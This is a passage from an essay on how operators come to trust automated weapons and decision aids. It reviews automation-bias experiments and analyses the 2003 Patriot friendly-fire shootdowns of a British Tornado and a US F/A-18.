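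The sergeant's trust also depends on what she knows about the gun. Lee and See distinguish information about a machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. The sergeant knows a lot about the gun's performance but little about its process or purpose. If she knew that the software relied mainly on speed and size, she could foresee trouble with a slow, low helicopter without having seen the gun encounter one. Lee and See also report that trust based on several of these kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile.

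Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust makes sense only when somebody can establish the right answer. They accept it for well-defined problems but think researchers have stretched it to decisions where the goals and options are unclear. The objection applies to some judgements about weapons use more than others. A patrol can often tell from the wreckage whether an object was a drone or a helicopter. But people may never agree on whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, so there may be no record of right answers against which to calibrate an operator's trust in software that estimates this.

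### Trust without personal experience

Most operators have some trust in a system before they've used it. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarises the three layers of trust described in Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 review. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational* trust depends on circumstances such as workload and the operator's state of mind. *Learned* trust comes from experience with the particular system, and it can start higher if the system has a good reputation.

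By this division, the pasteurisation equation mainly describes learned trust. A new sergeant who takes over the gun on day 61 has no experience of it, but her predecessor strongly recommends it and her commander has put it on the roster. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they've never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. Gossip can also create trust, though less reliably. In armed forces, rank adds to this effect. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes "trust by proxy", in which people trust a machine after watching how others treat it, and notes that leaders' habits shape those of their subordinates. The new sergeant may therefore trust the gun as much as her predecessor did, based on the same 200 engagements, while knowing even less about the conditions in which they took place.

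Training can raise or lower an operator's trust in automation. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. But according to Hobbs and colleagues, experts in a task may have less trust in a machine that has taken it over.

### Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how such background affects reliance. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

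In a task close to the sergeant's, participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds without time pressure and got feedback on each answer. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described in the instructions as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and could then change their answer. The experimenters also randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

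Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds when they could. When the advice came from AI, the likelihood of switching rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The likelihood was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are somewhat averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance.

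The switching rates alone don't prove that, because switching is the right choice when the advice is correct. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts resist bad advice, or that they reject good advice too. A further analysis supports the first explanation, at least for participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The figure at the high end is based on few people, however, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

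Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points on average, after controlling for other factors. The description had a larger effect on people who already had a favourable view of AI. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong followed AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

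Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That's plausible for the kind of background he and Kahn measured, which includes learning where AI goes wrong. It's less clear for an operator whose only experience is with one gun that has never visibly failed, because using it every day teaches her nothing about its errors. The experiment can't settle this, since no participant worked with the same weapon for two months.

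### What officers say they would trust

Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read descriptions of nine imaginary AI systems in a war against a major power and rated their trust in each system. The systems varied at random in nine features, including precision, autonomy and civilian casualties. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, which calls them a convenience sample that doesn't represent the American military.

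On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 when they were highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, but it made little difference which other countries used the technology. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems with no human to hold accountable.

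The pattern may hold outside the United States. Lushenko cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors.

Lushenko's survey shows that officers distinguish sensibly between systems described on paper. He takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey gave officers the precision and casualties before they answered, while the worry is that operators will defer when they have to infer these from a run of successes. An officer who answered the survey carefully could still stop checking the camera after such a run.

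### Operators who trust too little

Distrust can keep operators from using a good system. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Hobbs and colleagues describe research suggesting that people often expect automation to be perfect at first and then judge its errors more harshly than a human's. In one study, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off, even though they would lose its protection. Frequent false alarms have also led pilots to disable critical warnings.

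An operator who distrusts the system can still fail to control it. A sergeant who presses hold for every track exercises no more judgement about each object than one who never presses it. An operator who does look can also make things worse by trusting her own eyes too much. Suppose the gun mislabels five objects in 1,000 and her hurried look at the camera misidentifies 50 in 1,000, independently of the gun. If she overrules the gun whenever she disagrees with it, she will correct nearly all five of its errors but replace about 50 correct labels with wrong ones.

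That might still be justified if all 50 were harmless delays and the five were air ambulances. Against drones carrying explosives, it could get many people on the base killed. To decide which of her disagreements to act on, she has to know where the gun is better than she is and where it's worse, and she won't learn that if she has switched it off.

### From survey answers to conduct under fire

Ratings of trust can predict behaviour quite well in a laboratory. In Lee's pasteurisation experiments, trust, self-confidence and each operator's leanings together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. The operators rated a system they had just used and were about to use again for the same task.

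Surveys of officers can't show how experience affects trust, because they ask about systems that the officers have never operated. Lushenko acknowledges that his questionnaire didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and that it measured attitudes at only one point in time. He has also argued, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that approval and trust don't always go together. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. An officer who gives full autonomy the lowest score in a classroom may therefore let a gun fire on its own in combat when six tracks appear at once.

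Raeth and Reising tried to adapt the equation from the pasteurisation experiments to combat pilots. They added a term for danger, allowed faults of any size and let the pilot's memory extend beyond one trial. These additions came from the research literature, and the two had no measurements of pilots under fire. They noted that the original experiments took place in "benign" surroundings.

Surveys can still show which features make officers more willing to accept a weapon, and Horowitz and Kahn's test suggests which people are most likely to follow its advice. Neither can show how often the sergeant will check the camera in her third month. To find that out, researchers have to record what operators look at and which errors they miss.

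## How trust reduces checking

Researchers measure how much operators check by giving them an automated aid that sometimes fails and counting the failures they catch. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots in a flight simulator who shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they wouldn't. People with an aid often miss problems they would have caught without one, especially when they are busy. Researchers agree less about why this happens and whether it is always a mistake.

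These experiments usually count two kinds of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines an error of *omission* as failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and an error of *commission* as following its incorrect directions. The sergeant's mistake resembles both, because her gun gave her a wrong label, as in an error of commission, but she accepted it by doing nothing, as in an error of omission.

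### Steady reliability and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, throughout four half-hour sessions for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

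After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine performed consistently caught far fewer of its failures than those whose routine kept changing. Some of the consistent routines performed poorly, so complacency doesn't seem to require a high success rate. It may only require that the machine behave the same way for long enough. The sergeant's gun has been completely consistent, since all its labels so far have been correct.

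But when monitoring was the only task, people were very good at catching the failures, and the routine's reliability made no difference. A sergeant whose only job is to check one gun's labels might therefore do well, at least for half an hour. If she also has to answer the radio and watch a second gun, she will probably miss more failures, as people did when they had other tasks.

Participants in that experiment had many failures to catch, whereas a reliable weapon may fail only once during an operator's tour. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested the single-failure case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). They found that people doing several tasks at once were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session.

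### A helpful aid that caused new errors

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, psychologist Linda Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. In the study, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. If a gauge went into the red, they had ten seconds to respond. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

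Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right. A glance at a gauge could therefore expose any mistake.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

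Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had mishandled more than about a fifth of the events.

On average, these students believed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Even so, they followed most of its wrong instructions, so an operator can underestimate a machine's reliability and still check it too little.

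Differences between students fit the idea that trust reduces checking. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission and −0.44 for commission (0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Skitka's text describes the opposite relation, but the figures in her table don't support it.

### Simulated targeting and drone strikes

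Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman studied a task closer to weapons control in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Participants had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them. The automation was right either 60% or 80% of the time. One kind only organised the relevant information, while the other also recommended a decision. People were faster when the automation was correct. When the 80% version was wrong, their accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. When the 60% version was wrong, both kinds reduced accuracy.

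This suggests that a recommendation is riskier than a well-arranged display once people have some reason to rely on the machine. Someone who sees only organised data still has to choose a target, but the sergeant's gun has already selected one, and she has nine seconds to find a reason to disagree. Both versions of the automation were far less reliable than her gun appears to be, so the experiment can't show how far checking falls at 99% reliability.

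In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots carried out targeting and weapon release by hand, with partial automation, and with full automation. The paper warns that turning an active controller into a passive monitor can be a problem, particularly when society still holds that person responsible for the result.

The most direct test of deference in a decision to kill comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images, one at a time for 650 milliseconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried, and then heard whether a robot agreed. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The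 experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

In two experiments, a robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the online experiment (423 people). When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

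The reversals made participants much less accurate. In the laboratory, their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, and because the robot disagreed at random, about the same share of its objections were wrong. After it disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The machine's resemblance to a person made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than its projected image. Online, a plain machine that showed its assessment in a text box persuaded people to reverse their decisions 65.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid. A label on the sergeant's screen could plausibly be about as persuasive as either.

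These percentages may not apply directly to soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets and wasn't especially stressful, and they recommend repeating it with professionals. Participants also had to remember a symbol that had flashed past, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. Those who changed their answers in the laboratory had started out about 49% confident, compared with 66% for those who didn't. People switched far less often in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test, where they could look at the object while they decided.

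People in this experiment deferred to the robot even though they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. On a scale from 1 to 5, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on average and their own at 2.85. Months of visible success would presumably make people defer more, though nobody tested this in the experiment.

### Experiments with medical AI

Medicine has produced the most controlled research on decision-support systems, and there too the same aid can prevent or cause errors. In one experiment that Stein reviews, clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed written cases with the help of an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. In another experiment, trainee doctors read heart tracings with a system that the researchers had deliberately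 made inaccurate, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

Large language models can help more. In a trial that Stein cites, GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, raised accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but we can't infer from that what share of the remaining mistakes a doctor would catch.

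BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a small study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, which cut their error rate by almost three-quarters. The researchers attributed nearly half of the remaining errors to automation bias. A hospital would be right to adopt that system, even though doctors would misdiagnose some patients because they followed it.

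According to Stein, experts are generally less vulnerable to automation bias than novices, but they still make errors of omission and commission.

### Why people check less

One explanation is that people have limited attention and direct it where it seems to be needed. Parasuraman and colleagues' results support this, since participants caught the failures easily when they had nothing else to do. Attention that a machine frees can also go to something unrelated. Kahn and colleagues recount that Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. But limited attention can't be the full explanation. In Skitka's experiment, the students with an aid did no better at the joystick task than those without one and reported just as much effort, so it isn't obvious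 where their freed attention went.

Rarity may also matter, because people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking carefully, whatever they think of the machine. Skitka's experiment can't separate this effect from reliance on the automated aid. She attributed her students' lapses to the aid because students without one caught nearly all of the same six events. But those students had to notice 100 events themselves, while students with the aid had to notice only the six it hadn't announced. Rarity alone doesn't easily explain why people also missed the failures of a consistently unreliable routine, which were common.

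If the sergeant has stopped looking because she trusts the gun, news of a failure at another base might be enough to make her look again. If she has stopped because errors are rare, she could read the news, believe it and still find her attention wandering after an hour of correct labels.

People may also feel less responsible when a machine shares the job. In Skitka's study, students who agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the errors, because the students answered afterwards and some may have been explaining their lapses.

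Adding a second person doesn't seem to solve this. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The partner in each pair helped monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and the pairs did no better than those who worked alone. Neither training nor an on-screen reminder to verify made a significant difference to these omissions. Each partner might have assumed that the other was watching, or both might have been too busy. A force that puts two people beside the sergeant's gun shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

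Telling people they are accountable also has mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the study doesn't show that a commander can produce the same effect by giving an order.

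The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. If this happens with weapons, an operator might honestly report that she saw confirmation of a target when there was none. Investigators of the sergeant's mistake would need to know what was on her screen, and preferably where she was looking, because her memory alone would be weak evidence that she had checked.

### The case for checking a good system less

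Operators have limited time and attention, so it makes sense for them to check a machine that is almost always right less often than one that often fails. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent, because even someone who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, researchers have to show that she looked less often than she should have.

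How often is that? Let *p* be the chance that the gun's label is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm done by a wrong shot and *C* the average harm done by checking, mainly through delay. A check is worth making if

*pdL* > *C*

Suppose the gun is wrong once in 100 engagements and a check catches 80% of its errors. Checking every label then prevents eight wrong shots per 1,000 engagements. If the delay also lets two armed drones through, and each does as much harm as a wrong shot, the operator should check. If the gun improves to one error in 1,000, the checks prevent only 0.8 wrong shots but still let two drones through. Even a conscientious operator should then stop checking routinely, because the checks would cause more deaths than they prevent.

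People should sometimes leave control to an automated system. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of American F/A-18 fighters taking off from aircraft carriers. The pilot does not touch the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the Navy's manual, pilots should stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

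However, catapult launches are all much alike, and no enemy is looking for an angle that the computer handles badly. The argument for checking less is strongest when *p* is known and stable, but the sergeant doesn't know *p* for a slow object at dusk. Checking is also one of the ways she learns that *p* has changed, so if she stops, she may keep using an outdated value for a long time.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between the operator, who saves effort by not checking, and the people in the air ambulance, who are harmed if the label is wrong. If she cares more about saving effort than about their safety, her inattention may suit her even when it is morally wrong.

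It's hard to say how much of the inattention in the experiments was rational. Skitka's students could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate, and they thought the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time, so not checking looks like a plain mistake. But they were earning course credit, the joystick needed constant attention, and nobody would be hurt if they got a gauge wrong. A student might reasonably follow the aid to get the session over with. We expect soldiers to take more care when lives depend on it, but the experiments can't show how much more.

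### How 20 errors become seven and then 70

When a system becomes more reliable, its operator can check less and still let fewer errors through, but the reduced checking is dangerous if reliability later falls. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 90% are right. A wary operator catches 80% of the 100 errors, so 20 get through. Engineers then raise the system's reliability to 99%. The operator relaxes and catches only 30% of the errors, but there are now just ten, so seven get through. Later, conditions change, perhaps because the enemy adopts new tactics, and reliability drops back to 90%. The operator still catches only 30% of the errors, so 70 get through.

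| Situation | System's errors per 1,000 | Errors the operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable, operator catches 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 99% reliable, operator catches 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Back to 90%, operator still catches 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

In familiar conditions the improved system is clearly safer, even with a less attentive operator. It may also be safer overall. If a share *q* of its recommendations come in the changed conditions, an average of 7 + 63*q* errors per 1,000 get through. That stays below 20 unless *q* is more than about 21%. A force that expects the bad conditions only one day in 20 would therefore be right to prefer the new system on these figures. (This assumes that the old system would have stayed at 90% throughout, which is generous to it.)

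Even with the same average, though, the errors could be disastrous if they happened close together. All 70 might occur in a single week, at the start of an enemy offensive, and every gun with the same software might make them at the same time.

The operator's habits also affect how soon she notices that something has changed. If she catches a share *c* of the errors, the average number she misses before catching one is (1 − *c*)/*c*. For the wary operator this is 0.25, so she will probably catch the first error. For the relaxed one it is about 2.3, and each missed error may be a strike on the wrong target. The first error she catches may well restore her caution, since failures lower trust sharply, but the damage may already be done. Someone inspecting the wreckage of earlier strikes could warn her sooner.

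The new system is safer, but the operator appears to have less control over it. With the old system, she prevented four errors out of five, so what the weapon hit depended heavily on her judgement. With the new one, she prevents three errors in 1,000 recommendations, and nearly all of the improvement in safety comes from the engineers. When the conditions change, she still has the same screen, authority and hold key, but she misses 50 more errors than the wary operator would have.

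A force that counts only the errors that get through would see them fall from 20 to seven, and might conclude that its operators had improved. It would also have to count the errors they caught to discover that they had stopped checking. Even then, three errors caught out of ten is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A more reliable system makes fewer errors, so it takes longer to learn from ordinary use whether operators are still checking it.

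## What operators can decide in the seconds before firing

Air-defence crews have supervised automated weapons for longer than anyone else, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes in detail. In laboratory experiments, people missed machine errors that they could have caught by glancing at a gauge. The crews who shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 had no such gauge and very little time to decide whether to fire. They had to rely on a symbol on a screen and the opinion of the system they had formed before the war.

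### From radar contact to launch

The American Patriot system begins an engagement when its radar detects an object and starts to track it. Software classifies the object by its flight profile and by whether it answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

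The icon on an operator's screen shows only the software's classification of an object. To find out whether that classification is right, the operator needs other evidence. If there is no time to get any, the operator has only a general opinion of the software, based on its past performance, and this can replace a fresh judgement about the object.

How much time there is depends mostly on distance and speed. If the radar first recognises a threat at distance *D*, the interceptor has to leave before the threat reaches distance *m*, and the threat approaches at speed *v*, the crew have

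*t* = (*D* − *m*)/*v*

Suppose that *D* is 30 kilometres and *m* is 12 kilometres. The crew then have 60 seconds against an object flying at 300 metres a second and 20 seconds against one flying at 900. The software uses up some of this time before the icon appears. The crew can therefore use a 30-second phone call to check the slower object but not the faster one, even if the manual requires the call.

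### Why a veto differs from an approval

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, divides human control of weapons into five levels. The descriptions of the levels in the table come from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), and the verdicts come from Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
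|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Deliberates about a specific target before attacking | Ideal |
| 2 | Suggests a list of targets | Chooses from the list | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless stopped | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Unacceptable |

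The sergeant with the hold key is at level 4. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 3 and its automatic mode at level 4.

Sharkey bases the verdicts on a distinction between deliberate and automatic reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is slow, needs attention and breaks down under stress. Automatic reasoning is quick, but people using it suppress doubt, tend to accept what they are offered and ignore missing evidence. He rejects level 3 because it encourages automation bias, and cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve recommendations became significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. Level 4 adds a short deadline, which leaves even less room for doubt. The attack also goes ahead if nobody intervenes, which Sharkey thinks undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

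Whether a weapon fires when its operator runs out of time to decide can matter a great deal. In an invented example, software wrongly labels 100 objects hostile. The operator recognises 42 of the labels as wrong, accepts 28, and is still undecided about 30 when time runs out. If the weapon needs her approval, it fires at the 28 objects she misjudged. If she has only a veto, it also fires at the 30 she was undecided about, for a total of 58 wrong shots, even though her judgements and the evidence are the same. But if the 100 objects are real missiles and she is again undecided about 30, a weapon that needs her approval doesn't fire at those 30 in time, while one with a veto does.

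Whether to rely on a veto (level 4) depends on what the system is likely to have mislabeled. During a heavy missile attack, a force could reasonably prefer the veto. Hawley thinks ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for direct human participation, so a general ban on level 4 would leave some troops with little protection. Sharkey's objection is much stronger when many of the aircraft in the area are friendly or civilian.

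Bode and Watts argue that the difference between approval and veto can disappear in practice, because an operator who must approve at machine speed effectively has only a brief chance to object. That seems right about an operator who presses the key by habit, but it is wrong about one who hesitates, because hesitation stops a weapon that needs approval but not one that fires unless vetoed. A brief hesitation would probably have saved two lives in the first of the 2003 shootdowns.

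### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet as it began its descent, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the inquiry found.

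The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system picked up the Tornado. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed the crew a symbol for one coming straight at them. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

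The crew did query the aircraft's IFF but got no answer. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew almost certainly didn't know, because the cockpit did not show every failure of this kind. Patriot's encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and it had little information about what else was flying.

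The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence, their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on recognising typical threats rather than on false alarms or the threats Iraq actually posed. The crew fired, which complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Scharre points out that Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, although Sharkey gives the Patriot shootdowns as an example of what happens when operators have only a short time to veto an attack.

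It is hard to blame the crew much, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at their own radar, and waiting for more evidence could have killed them. But the missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, and nobody had prepared them for the symbol to be wrong.

### Where the crews' trust came from

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Its staff read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the results. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.

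Hawley traces the crews' trust to the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot seemed to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training never included this warning, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Crews practised what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills", and units put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

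Patriot had earned its reputation against ballistic missiles, and in 2003 it did very well against them again. That record misled crews into also trusting the system to tell whether an object was a missile at all. Lee and See would call this poor specificity. The crews' trust was also second-hand, since most operators in 2003 had presumably not fought in 1991 and knew of the earlier successes only from their instructors and commanders.

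Hawley's explanation is persuasive but has limits. Nobody measured how often these crews questioned a classification before the war, and an investigator who already knows they fired on a friendly aircraft will tend to see over-trust. Hawley wasn't relying only on hindsight, though, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and only one was firing doctrine and training. A working transponder in the Tornado would have prevented the shootdown even if the crew had trusted the system just as much.

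### A second look that became an order to fire

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to look again before Patriot fired, so they told units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but would not shoot until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

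Electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The interceptor used its own radar seeker for the last part of its flight, and the seeker apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that they ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. The case is weaker evidence about trust than the Tornado case, because the director both accepted a false track and lost track of the mode, and someone who distrusted the software could have made the same mistake. It does show that an added human step may be worth little if the people involved don't know what it does,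 since nobody recognised that the step they had installed was an approval.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No further friendly-fire launches followed, but Hawley notes that permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and that luckily Iraq fired no more. Scharre argues that if nobody had been able to halt the Patriot, it might have shot down many more aircraft, because the conditions that led to the loss of the Tornado could easily have recurred.

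### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board put at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

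The same events give two different error rates. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But those two were among only 11 engagements by American units, so 18% of engagements were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. A manufacturer could honestly quote the first rate, but the second is closer to what an operator needs when a hostile symbol appears, because by then the software has already set aside the thousands of flights it recognised as harmless.

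The ratio also changes what a missing IFF reply means. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer and that missiles never answer. If there are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, 80 of them will be silent. A silent track is therefore 80 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, before anyone considers how it is flying. A missile-like flight path makes a missile more likely, but the odds become even only if that path is 80 times as common among missiles as among silent friendly aircraft. Very broad classification criteria make so large a difference less likely.

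The one-in-50 figure is invented, and crews can't apply a monthly average to every minute of a war, because missiles may briefly outnumber aircraft in one part of the sky during an attack. But the Defense Science Board found that IFF had performed "very poorly" and that training exercises had shown this many times. It added that about 60 Patriot units together could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere. Crews had learned to work in a way that would suit a heavy missile attack. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

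### When the display is right and the crew is wrong

More human control would not have helped in every case. In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship had Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking and engaging air threats. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, however, reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

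The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. The crew probably read the system's data in light of the attack they expected. If they had trusted that data more than their own impression, the passengers would probably have lived.

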